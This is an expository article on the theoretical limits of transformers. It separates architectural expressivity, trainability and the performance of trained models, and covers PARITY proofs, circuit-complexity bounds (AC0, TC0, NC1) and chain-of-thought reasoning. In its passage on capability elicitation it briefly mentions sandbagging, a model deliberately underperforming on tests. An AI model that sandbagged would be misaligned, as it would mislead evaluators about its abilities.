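# Limits of an Architecture, Limits of Its Training and Limits of a Trained Model

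## Three different claims that a model cannot do a task

A statement such as "language models cannot do long multiplication" may describe a limit of the models' design, of the way they are trained, or of one particular trained model. People who argue over it often have different limits in mind. A mathematician can prove that no network of a given design computes a certain function. An experimenter can find that the usual training method fails to find a solution that exists. A tester can report that a particular product got a third of its sums wrong.

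Theorists use different names for this distinction. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) divide the theory of transformers, the design behind most language models, into studies of expressivity and trainability, and call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. In *Sandbox for the Blackbox*, Liu, Makkuva and Lee distinguish representation, optimization and generalization, which splits the question of training into the last two. Most of the theory so far concerns expressivity, and *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) describes much of that work as "largely detached from learnability".

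### Architecture, parameters and training

An architecture is a formula with blanks in it. In y = ax + b, for example, the blanks a and b are the parameters, and each way of filling them gives one straight line. Training is a procedure, such as least squares, for filling the blanks from examples. The result, say y = 2x + 1, is a trained model.

Fitting a line y = ax + b to data can show all three kinds of limit. The architecture is limited because no choice of a and b makes a line follow a parabola, however much data one collects. Training is limited when a poor fitting method fails to find a line that passes through every point. A trained model is limited when its values of a and b are wrong for the data, as y = 2x + 1 is for data from y = 3x, even though another line is right.

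A neural network is a much longer formula, with up to billions of parameters. Write θ for a complete setting of the parameters and f_θ for the function the network then computes. The architecture class is the set of functions f_θ for all possible θ. Training usually means gradient descent, in which a program works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error on some examples, makes those changes, and repeats. The outcome depends on the data, the measure of error, the optimizer's details and the random starting parameters. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that after training, the parameters stay fixed while people use the model.

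### How a transformer works

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and produces one more token. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position.

Attention then moves information between positions. From its own vector, each position i computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, using matrices whose entries are parameters. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores s_i1, s_i2, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

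α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_in))

The result at position i is the weighted average α_i1 v_1 + … + α_in v_n, which is then transformed by another parameter matrix. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the result comes from the first position. If the scores are equal, the weighted average is the plain mean. When the values are bits, this mean is the fraction of ones, which allows attention to count them.

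After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention step and the feed-forward network together make a layer, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In language models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Each run is a single pass. If the model writes intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before its answer, it gets many passes.

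The parameters do not include the input length n. The same matrices apply at position 5 and at position 5,000. Kolaitis and Sengupta compare this to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that can process a string of any length. Real models do have a maximum input length, for example 256,000 tokens.

### The claims in words and symbols

PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. For bits x_1, …, x_n the answer is (x_1 + … + x_n) mod 2, which is 0 for even and 1 for odd. The string 10110 has three ones, so its answer is 1. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) defines PARITY equivalently as the set of strings over the letters a and b with an even number of a's. A child can solve it by going along the string and turning a coin over at each 1. But changing any single bit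 changes the answer, so someone who has seen all the bits but one still cannot tell the answer.

Let g be the correct answer function for a task, such as PARITY. An expressivity claim is that every setting of the parameters goes wrong somewhere:

for every θ there is an input x with f_θ(x) ≠ g(x)

A learnability claim brings in a training algorithm A, a number of examples m and a distribution D from which both the training examples and the test inputs come. Write err(f) for the probability that f is wrong on a fresh input from D, and S for the random training set. The claim is that A too often returns a bad model:

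Pr[ err(A(S)) > ε ] > δ

Here ε is the tolerable error and δ is the tolerable probability that a run exceeds it. This means that A fails the usual standard for successful learning, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A full statement also limits how long A may run.

A trained-model claim concerns one setting θ̂, used in one way u, on inputs from one source:

the model θ̂, used in way u, errs on a fraction r of inputs from D

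### Which claims follow from which

If an expressivity claim holds for single passes of an architecture, then every trained model of that architecture is wrong on some input in a single pass, because its weights are one of the settings the claim covers. Its average error can still be almost zero. Suppose a network's best setting handles every 100-bit string except the string of all ones. On random 100-bit strings its error rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹, so testing on random strings would almost certainly never find the failure.

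A limit on expressivity therefore implies a limit on learnability only under a stronger premise, that err(f_θ) > ε for every θ. Under that premise, no algorithm can succeed with any amount of data, because no good parameter setting exists. Without it, training may still bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

Training may fail to find a solution that the architecture can express, and PARITY is the standard example. Lin and Barcelo note that a transformer with softmax attention can express PARITY, but that gradient descent seems hardly ever to reach parameters that do so. Another procedure may still succeed where gradient descent fails. A "learning algorithm" that ignores its data and outputs parameters worked out by hand for PARITY succeeds with no examples. A theorem that rules out every possible learning algorithm therefore has to concern a family of target functions, and the learner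 must not be given the correct one in advance.

Less artificial changes to the training procedure also matter. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether a given edge exists in a graph. The networks failed when the training signal covered only the final answer, but they could learn the task when the signal covered every edge.

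A learnability claim gives only odds about one particular trained model. With δ = 0.05, the claim is that more than one run in twenty comes out badly, and the model in hand may be from one of the good runs. Likewise, a bad model is weak evidence about the procedure and weaker still about the architecture. Altabaa and colleagues also asked five pretrained language models to decide which of two bits is in the majority in a string, without letting them reason step by step. The models had some success on short strings but failed as the strings grew. Small transformers that the team trained from scratch learned the task and could still do it on strings eight times as long as any in training. The language models' failure therefore cannot come from the transformer design itself. The researchers point instead to tokenization, training data and the rest of the training recipe.

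One success refutes a claim of impossibility if it matches the claim. A trained network with error below ε refutes the claim that no parameter setting achieves that error, and the claim that its training procedure never finds such a setting. It does not refute a worst-case expressivity claim, which covers all inputs. Refuting that requires a proof that the network is correct on every input. The network refutes a learnability claim about how often training runs fail only if the claim is that practically all of them do.

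Failures are much less decisive. A training procedure that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail on five runs in a row, each from a different random start, about one time in twenty. With twenty straight failures, the success rate that gives the same odds drops to 14%. These estimates hold only for the procedure tested, so a different optimizer or different data requires a new set of runs.

### Growing inputs and lookup tables

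An expressivity claim usually covers input strings of every length while keeping the network's size fixed, though some theories let the precision of its numbers grow slowly. The claim covers every length, even though real models have a maximum, because at any single length a large enough network can do the task.

There are 2⁸ = 256 strings of 8 bits, so a table with 256 entries can answer PARITY, or any other yes-or-no question, for all of them. A feed-forward network can hold this table once attention has gathered the eight bits in one place. For PARITY, the network can use one unit for each of the 128 strings with an odd number of ones. If a string s has k ones, its unit adds the input bits where s has a one, subtracts the input bits where s has a zero, then subtracts k − 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. When the input is s, the unit gives k − (k − 1) = 1. Any other input differs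 from s in at least one bit, so the total is zero or less and the unit gives 0. The sum of the 128 units is therefore 1 if the input has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, which is PARITY.

Each additional bit doubles the size of the table, which has about 4.3 billion entries at 32 bits and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at 64 bits. A network of fixed size that is right at every length must compute the answer by some method, and theorists want to know whether the architecture can implement one. Strobl and colleagues make this point formally. If strings have a maximum length, every set of them is finite, and the classes of problems that theory is meant to distinguish become identical. Proofs have to restrict width for a similar reason. Altabaa and colleagues note that if a transformer's vectors may grow with the input, it can collect the entire input at one position, and the feed-forward network can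 do the rest.

Under this convention, an impossibility proof guarantees failure at some input length but may not give a useful estimate of that length. Liu and colleagues warn that inputs of practical size may lie well within the theoretical limit. Strobl and colleagues answer that the practical maximum keeps rising, and that some theoretical limits seem to matter at modest lengths, since transformers in earlier experiments failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 bits. That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows a failure of training, and the proofs do not rule out a large enough transformer computing PARITY on 50 bits. Liu and colleagues prefer to state results as the network size required for a given input length. Such results are easier to apply, since one can at least compare the required size with that of a real model at a real length.

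### Approximation, estimation and optimization

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide the error of a trained model into parts that roughly match the three claims. Their analysis compares four functions:

- f*, the best possible predictor of any kind
- f_F, the best predictor within the family F, which here is the architecture class
- f_m, the member of F with the lowest error on the m training examples
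- f̃, the function that the optimizer actually returns when it stops

The excess error of the trained model, averaged over random training sets, is then

err(f̃) − err(f*) = [err(f_F) − err(f*)] + [err(f_m) − err(f_F)] + [err(f̃) − err(f_m)]

The bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. Approximation error comes from the architecture. It corresponds to an average expressivity limit, so it can be close to zero even where a worst-case limit holds. Estimation error comes from having only a sample of the data, and optimization error comes from searching imperfectly; both concern learnability. A claim about a trained model concerns the total error for one run, and the size of each part cannot be determined from a test score alone.

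Further evidence can sometimes show which kind of error caused a failure. For PARITY on 8 bits, a network with room for the 128-unit lookup table has zero approximation error. If all 256 strings are in the training set, a network that fits the training set is right everywhere, so the estimation error is also zero and any remaining error is optimization error. When Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on 65,536 examples of this size, accuracy stayed near chance even on the training examples, so they suspect that optimization is the main barrier. Several theories of expressivity had correctly predicted that transformers would fail at PARITY, but apparently for the wrong reason, namely that the idealized transformers they describe cannot compute it.

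Reducing one part of the error can also increase another. A larger family lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error, and it takes longer to search. More examples lower estimation error but take more computing time. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that, on a fixed time budget, optimizing more exactly may require fewer examples or a simpler family, and so may only move the error from one part to another. A disappointing run on a fixed budget is therefore hard to attribute to the architecture.

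Theorists often know only upper bounds on the estimation error, and for some very large networks in practical use, the classical bounds are too loose to guarantee learning. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) stresses that this does not prove learning impossible. The split into three terms assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a model trained on short strings and tested on long ones can fail in a way that none of the terms measures.

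### The model and the system around it

People usually use a trained model f_θ as part of a system that also includes its prompt, its sampling rule, any tools it can call and the program that runs it. A model that fails at PARITY in a single pass may succeed with the same parameters if it writes down a running tally or calls a program that counts the ones. A proof about single passes is therefore not a proof about the whole system. In tests by Altabaa and colleagues, language models without step-by-step reasoning struggled with most tasks as inputs grew, whereas GPT-5 with reasoning solved most of them up to the largest size tested.

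Elicitation means finding the prompt, tools or light further training that bring out an ability a model already has. It is why the trained-model claim includes the words "used in way u". *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without those words, a claim about a model's capabilities "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". It also cites work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation on certain tasks outweighed the differences between versions of the model.

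*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) holds that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) explains that a test measures what the tester's prompts, surrounding software and budget for further training managed to elicit, and somebody with better ones may elicit more. This seems right for claims that a model cannot do a task, but a test can still bound a model's error rate from above and below when the model is used in one fixed way. If it gets 300 of 1,000 random inputs wrong, its error rate for that use is 30%, give or take about three points.

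Measuring the most a model can do requires a different kind of trial from measuring its average performance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) observes that only averages require large samples. In a few long trials, a person can step in when a CAPTCHA or a broken server stops the model for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The paper also warns that benchmarks can overstate ability, because their tasks tend to resemble those that current training methods suit best and to leave out the messiness of real work. A high score is a lower bound on the model's ability at the benchmark, but possibly not at the job the benchmark is meant to represent.

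Researchers have not agreed on how much further training still counts as elicitation. Strictly speaking, any change to the parameters makes a new trained model. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a dilemma in measuring what models can do without visible reasoning. Heavy training on the test task may give the model new abilities, but with too little training, the tester may miss abilities the model already has, for instance because it is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

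## Proofs about what a transformer can compute in a single pass

Proving that no transformer can compute a given function requires an exact definition of a transformer, and theorists have used several. The definitions differ mainly in how attention spreads its weight over positions and in how many bits each number may have. Transformers can compute PARITY under only some of these definitions.

### Hard attention cannot compute PARITY

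*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proofs of this kind. Its strongest result is about hard attention. A transformer layer usually has several attention heads, which are separate attention computations that run in parallel. With hard attention, each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score, or on the earliest such position if there is a tie.

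Hahn proves that for any hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads, one can fix a small share of the input bits, say 10%, so that the output depends on at most c of the others. This holds for every long enough string, and c does not grow with the string's length. Such a transformer therefore cannot compute PARITY. Once more than c bits are free, at least one of them has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the correct answer but not the transformer's, so the transformer is wrong on exactly half of the strings with those fixed bits.

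The proof works because a hard-attention head passes on information from only one position. If a few bits are fixed to values that produce the head's highest scores, the remaining bits don't affect its output. Hahn uses a probabilistic argument to show that fixing one small set of bits can restrict all the first layer's heads in this way. Each vector after the first layer then depends on a bounded number of bits, so the layer's attention is no longer needed. Repeating the argument removes the other layers one at a time.

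This proof holds for any precision, any parameter size and any feed-forward networks, but only for tasks whose answer is still undetermined after a few input bits are fixed. It doesn't apply to checking that a string is all ones, for example. Hard attention can do this because a head can find a zero if there is one, and a single zero determines the answer.

### With soft attention, one bit matters less and less

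Real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Suppose that all attention scores lie between −B and B. A position gets the largest possible weight when its own score is B and all the others are −B:

e^B / (e^B + (n − 1)e^(−B)) ≤ e^(2B) / n

With B = 2, the numerator on the right is e⁴, or about 54.6. At n = 1,000, no position can get more than 5.5% of the weight, and at n = 100,000 the limit is 0.055%. Flipping one bit changes the vector at that position, but the weighted averages elsewhere change by at most this fraction of the difference. Hahn follows the change through a fixed number of layers and shows that its effect on the final output is at most a constant divided by n. This step assumes that no other operation in the network magnifies a difference by more than a fixed factor.

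Two strings that differ in one bit need opposite answers for PARITY, but on long strings the transformer's outputs for them are almost the same. Its probabilities therefore approach 50%, and Hahn proves that its loss approaches that of guessing. The transformer can still answer every string correctly. For example, if it gives "odd" a probability of 50.001% on every odd string and 49.999% on every even one, the likelier answer is always right. Hahn does not claim that accuracy must fall, and explains that proving equally strong limits on the accuracy of soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

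### A transformer that does compute PARITY

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, worked out by hand the parameters of a two-layer softmax transformer that computes PARITY at every length. It puts a start marker at position 0, so a string of five bits occupies n = 6 positions. The position vectors include i/n, which is not a standard choice, and a number that alternates between +1 and −1. Let k be the number of ones. For the string 10110, k = 3, and the computation goes as follows:

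1. A head in the first layer gives every position equal weight. The average it computes is k/n, here 3/6. The start marker supplies 1/n in the same way.
2. At each position i, the feed-forward network computes [max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n. This is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else, so position 3 now carries a flag of 1/6.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even positions. The network subtracts the second head's result from the first's. The difference is positive if the flag stands at an odd position, which means that k is odd.

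For even n, the final value is 2 tanh(c)/n² if k is odd and −2 tanh(c)/n² if k is even, where c is any positive constant. With c = 1, the string 10110 gives 0.042, and the model's probability for "odd" is about 51.1%. At n = 1,000 the value is 0.0000015 and the probability is 50.00004%. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on random strings of up to 1,000 bits. It got all of them right, and its confidence fell as the strings got longer, as Hahn's result predicts.

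Layer normalization can restore the confidence. This standard operation shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1, dividing by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0, values of 0.042 and 0.0000015 come out the same size, and a final multiplication can then make the model arbitrarily confident. But software always sets ε above zero. At the common setting of ε = 0.00001, the operation magnifies a value at most 316 times, so confidence still fades as strings grow.

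The two papers are consistent because their assumptions differ. Hahn's impossibility theorem applies only when each head takes its information from one position, whereas the construction begins by averaging over all positions. Hahn's result about confidence allows averaging, but it requires bounded scores and smooth operations, and normalization with ε = 0 is not smooth. Chiang and Cholak also suggest multiplying attention scores by log n, which removes the bound on scores. The largest possible weight is then limited only by n^(2B)/n, which does not shrink as n grows if B is at least ½.

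Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, correctly reports Hahn's theorem as a result about hard attention, but drops that condition in the next sentence, which states that "transformers are provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale". The three models in that study use softmax attention, which the theorem does not cover. "Regardless of scale" is wrong even for hard attention, since a large enough transformer can compute parity for inputs up to any given maximum length. Hahn proves that the number of layers, heads or parameters must grow with that maximum.

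### AC0, TC0 and NC1

Most later results compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes n bits and passes them through gates, each of which computes one bit from its inputs. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit handles only one input length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each n. Three classes of problems matter here, and in all of them the size may grow only as a polynomial in n:

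- AC0 has AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, and the depth stays fixed as n grows.
- TC0 also has fixed depth, but adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 has gates with at most two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to log n.

PARITY is in TC0 but not in AC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the early 1980s that it lies outside AC0, and Hahn's method of fixing input bits descends from theirs. Johan Håstad later showed that AC0 circuits can hardly do better than guessing on random strings. A TC0 circuit can compute PARITY with majority gates. Adding constant inputs turns a majority gate into one that tests for at least j ones. For each odd j, the circuit checks for exactly j ones by testing for at least j and fewer than j + 1, and an OR gate combines the results. PARITY is also in NC1, since a circuit can take the parity of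 neighbouring pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 bits.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it. The section on conditional proofs covers the status of this conjecture.

### Why transformers with logarithmic precision lie in TC0

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) assume that every vector inside the transformer takes at most c log₂ n bits for some constant c. That is enough to store a position in the input, but not the whole input. They then build a threshold circuit that simulates the transformer layer by layer.

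The main tool is a lookup table. A function of c log₂ n bits has only 2^(c log₂ n) = n^c possible inputs. A circuit can give each possible input its own AND gate and combine these gates with ORs, which takes depth 3 and polynomial size. With n = 1,000 and c = 2, the table has about a million rows. The rest of the proof goes like this:

1. The starting vector at each position depends only on the token and the position, so a table computes it in depth 3.
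2. The attention score of one position for another, already exponentiated, depends on two vectors, or 2c log₂ n bits. A table again computes it in depth 3. The circuit has one copy of the table for each pair of positions, and all the copies work in parallel.
3. The denominator of softmax is a sum of n numbers. These have too many bits in total for a table of polynomial size, but a circuit with majority gates can add n numbers in some fixed depth, D.
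4. Another table of depth 3 divides each score by the denominator and multiplies the result by the vector.
5. A second addition of depth D yields the weighted average.
6. The feed-forward network works on a fixed number of short vectors, so a last table of depth 3 replaces it.

Each layer adds depth 9 + 2D, and a transformer with L layers needs a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L. The input length n does not appear in this formula, so the transformer computes only functions in TC0. Only the two additions need majority gates.

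Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a program with very little memory can print the circuit for any given n. This property, called uniformity, rules out circuit families that have the answers to an unsolvable problem built in, one for each input length. Strobl and colleagues report that the two researchers later proved the result under a stricter form of uniformity. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the fact that a layer processes all positions at once, which also makes transformers fast to train. They speculate that any architecture this parallel will face similar limits.

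*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) largely rules out rounding as the source of the limit. Instead of using tables, it shows that TC0 circuits can directly carry out the arithmetic, including division, square roots and exponentials, on numbers whose length in bits grows as any polynomial in n. The proof also covers exact softmax transformers, with no rounding, if their output stays clear of the decision threshold by some margin. That margin can be as small as 2^(−p(n)) for a polynomial p, which is far smaller than the margin of about 1/n² in the PARITY construction.

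### How attention and precision change the result

Theorists also study average-hard attention, which splits the weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) defines it as the limit of softmax as the temperature dividing the scores falls to zero. A head can average over the whole string by giving every position the same score. Chiang notes that average-hard transformers with suitable position vectors recognize a family of languages that includes PARITY. The ability to average therefore matters more here than the ability to give lower-scoring positions some weight.

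| Attention | Bits per number | Computable problems lie in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, one position | any number | AC0 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Softmax or average-hard | fixed | AC0 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Softmax | grow with log n | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | grow with a polynomial in n | TC0 | Chiang |
| Average-hard, no layer normalization | any number | TC0 | Chiang |

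If its numbers have a fixed number of bits, even a softmax transformer can compute only functions in AC0, so it cannot compute PARITY at every length. The hand-built network, for example, has to distinguish k/n from (k + 1)/n. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are 1/2,048 apart, so beyond about 2,000 positions, different counts start to round to the same number. Kurtulush tested models in this format, so one could defend the narrower claim that a transformer of fixed size and fixed precision cannot compute PARITY on strings of unlimited length.

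### Composing permutations of five objects

TC0 circuits can compute PARITY, so showing the limits of log-precision transformers requires a harder task. One candidate is deciding whether five cups in a row end up in their original order after a list of n shuffles, each one of the 5! = 120 permutations of five objects. A person can do this by following the cups through the list. A circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes a number of rounds proportional to log n, which puts the task in NC1.

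David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete, which means that very simple circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into this task. If TC0 circuits could do the task, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. If the classes differ, no log-precision transformer can do the task at every length in a single pass. With four or fewer objects, the group of permutations has a simpler structure, and the task is in TC0.

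Chiang gives another example that is closer to ordinary reasoning. The problem of working out whether a formula such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1) is true is also NC1-complete, although transformers can check that the formula is written correctly. Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers also cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly, on the weaker assumption that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. All these limits apply to a single pass and can disappear if the model writes intermediate steps.

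### What an upper bound leaves open

Placing transformers inside TC0 shows that they cannot compute functions outside that class, but not that they can compute every function in it. For an input of length n, a TC0 circuit may have n¹⁰ gates, whereas a transformer layer of fixed width computes roughly n² scores for each head and n feed-forward results, so transformers may have too little capacity for some functions in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether their bound is tight. They show that transformers can evaluate TC0 circuits, but only if the input includes a description of the circuit.

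Kolaitis and Sengupta report that hard-attention transformers cannot solve some problems in AC0, so the AC0 upper bound is not tight. They also report that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with the input length. The vectors of an ordinary transformer do not grow this way.

Kurtulush classes two multiple-choice benchmarks as TC0 tasks and says that such tasks "already fit" in a single pass. Membership in TC0 does not guarantee this, because PARITY is also in TC0 and the same paper holds that transformers cannot compute it.

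### Limits that need no conjecture

The permutation result would fail if TC0 turned out to equal NC1. Other proofs avoid this risk by counting how many bits can pass from one part of the input to another. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou use this method in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) to study function composition in a single layer. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the birthplace of each of n possible mothers, and ends with the question "Where was Sam's mother born?" If f gives a person's mother and g gives a person's birthplace, the answer is g(f(Sam)).

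Consider what the list of birthplaces can contribute at the last position. Each head computes a weighted average there. The birthplace entries add d numbers to the numerator, where d is the length of the head's value vectors, and one number to the denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, their whole contribution comes to H(d + 1)p bits. These bits cannot depend on who Sam's mother is, because in a single layer no position has yet looked that up. They must therefore contain enough to answer for every possible mother, which means that they must determine the entire list. If there are also n possible birthplaces, the list takes n log₂ n bits to specify. The layer must fail on some prompts if

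H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

A layer in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads and value vectors of length 128, with 16 bits per number, so the left side is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. The right side exceeds this once each list in the prompt has about 5,300 entries. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some fraction of answers is wrong. Adding a second layer removes the difficulty, because the first layer can bring the mother's name to the last position and the second can look up the birthplace.

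Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the idea to any fixed number of layers with a longer chain of lookups. They prove that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out what they call L-sequential function composition if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the length of the prompt. The proof relies on a feature of decoders, the type used for language models: whatever the early part of a prompt passes on, it has to compute without any knowledge of what comes later. Encoders, in which every position can use the whole input, lack this restriction. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that similar limits for encoders would imply new limits on circuits that nobody currently knows how to prove.

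Extending the proof to several layers gives a very weak bound. For the Llama dimensions above, Hdp is 65,536, or 2¹⁶. Even with L = 1, the exponent is only 1/16, so the guarantee starts at prompts of 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. For the 28 layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model, Kurtulush puts the threshold at about 10 to the power of 10^34.4 tokens. Chen, Peng and Wu offer their theorem as a theoretical justification for earlier experiments in which transformers struggled with multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles. But the theorem applies only to far longer prompts, so it cannot explain those failures. The failures and the limit it proves may still both stem from the shortage of sequential steps. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* more modestly calls such results "mere warnings" and notes that language models often get compositions wrong at sizes far below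 those its theorem covers.

### Average-case limits for sparse attention

Most of the limits above are worst-case, so a model subject to them could still have an average error close to zero. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (November 2026) addresses this weakness for models that use top-k sparse attention, which saves computation by selecting k positions for each query and ignoring the rest.

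Information can still reach a position indirectly. If each position reads k others in every layer, then after L layers it can in principle have received something from k^L positions. With k = 2,048 and two layers, that is about 4.2 million, more than the length of most prompts. The paper constructs a function that full attention can compute with two layers and vectors whose length grows only with log n. It proves, without assuming any conjecture, that sparse attention fails on this function on average, even if k^L is far larger than the input. For a fixed number of layers and small vectors, the paper also gives sparse transformers that succeed with a k close to the proven minimum, so the bound cannot be improved much.

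"Average" here refers to inputs drawn from a distribution that suits the constructed function, and these may look nothing like ordinary text. The paper's subtitle is "Why Open-Source LLMs Are Falling Behind?", but a theorem about one function cannot explain why, because models also differ in size, data and training.

### Models of fixed size and context length

Membership in TC0 does not imply any particular failure in a model with a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length. In the permutation task, suppose that in each layer every position fetches one vector from an earlier position and combines it with its own. After one layer, each position can hold the composition of the last two permutations, after two layers the last four, and after 20 layers the last 2²⁰, or just over a million. A feed-forward network with a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 rows can combine the two vectors, and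 attention scores of about ±12 are enough to single out one position in a million. A 20-layer transformer could therefore compose a million permutations in one pass, even if TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured. The conjecture implies only that no fixed number of layers is enough for every length.

Hahn's result about confidence is similarly loose at realistic input lengths. With B = 2, one head per layer and feed-forward networks that don't magnify differences, the constant in the proof is about 164 million after two layers. The bound on the output therefore guarantees nothing useful until the input has hundreds of millions of tokens. Larger attention scores raise that length further, and scores of only about ±5.8 are enough for a head to put half of its weight on one position out of 100,000.

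The one-layer inequality is the most practical of these results because one can plug in a model's dimensions and get a specific length. But deployed language models have dozens of layers, and for them the theorems mainly describe how requirements grow. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a model whose context keeps getting longer will eventually need more layers, or need to write out intermediate steps, to keep composing permutations correctly. But these theorems don't explain why a 32-layer model would fail on a list of 50 permutations, since six layers of the kind described above would be enough. The cause is more likely to be how the model was trained or how the tester used it.

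## Proofs about transformers that write out intermediate steps

The limits in the previous section come from a fixed number of layers. A model that writes a chain of thought runs the same layers again for each token and can use what it has written so far. This removes most of those limits if the model writes enough steps, and theorists can partly calculate how many it needs.

### How writing a token adds depth

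Within a single pass, results move only upward through the layers. A vector in layer 5 can affect layer 6 at its own and later positions, but it can't affect layer 4. Writing a token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, because the token enters the next pass at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can perform up to 101 × 32 = 3,232 layers of computation in sequence. However, each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information to the next pass.

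For PARITY, the model can write a running answer. With the string 10110100, it writes:

| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last entry is 0, so the number of ones is even. Each new token depends only on the previous running answer r (0 at the start) and the next input bit x. The previous answer is already at the current position, and an attention head can fetch the next input bit, which is always seven positions back. The feed-forward network then computes r + x − 2 max(0, r + x − 1), which is 1 if r and x differ and 0 if they match. For strings of n bits the distance is n − 1, so a network that works at every length must also compute the next bit's position. Much of the effort in the proofs goes into this kind of lookup.

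### What a given number of steps can compute

Writing out about log n intermediate steps, where n is the input length, adds almost no computational power to a transformer. Li and colleagues prove this with a circuit that tries every possible chain of steps at once. If the input has 1,000 tokens and the model writes 10 bits before answering, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains, and the circuit has a separate part for each. Each part takes its chain as given, checks that the transformer would have written every token in it, and computes the answer. Only one chain passes the check, and an OR gate outputs its answer. All the checks run in parallel, so the circuit's depth doesn't grow with n. In general, c log₂ n bits require n^c parts, which is still polynomial. Transformers with logarithmic precision therefore stay in TC0, and those with fixed precision stay in AC0. The argument doesn't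 extend to n steps, because the circuit would then need 2ⁿ parts.

In *LED*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the TC0 result to masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. They also show that diffusion models able to rewrite earlier tokens can compute everything in NC1 with polynomially many revisions, even in a workspace of fixed size.

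A chain about as long as the input is much more useful. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that, on an input of length n, n + 1 steps are enough for any task that a finite automaton can do. One such task is tracking five cups through n shuffles. The automaton has 120 states, one for each arrangement of the cups, and the transformer writes down the arrangement after each shuffle. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer can do this task in a single pass for every n.

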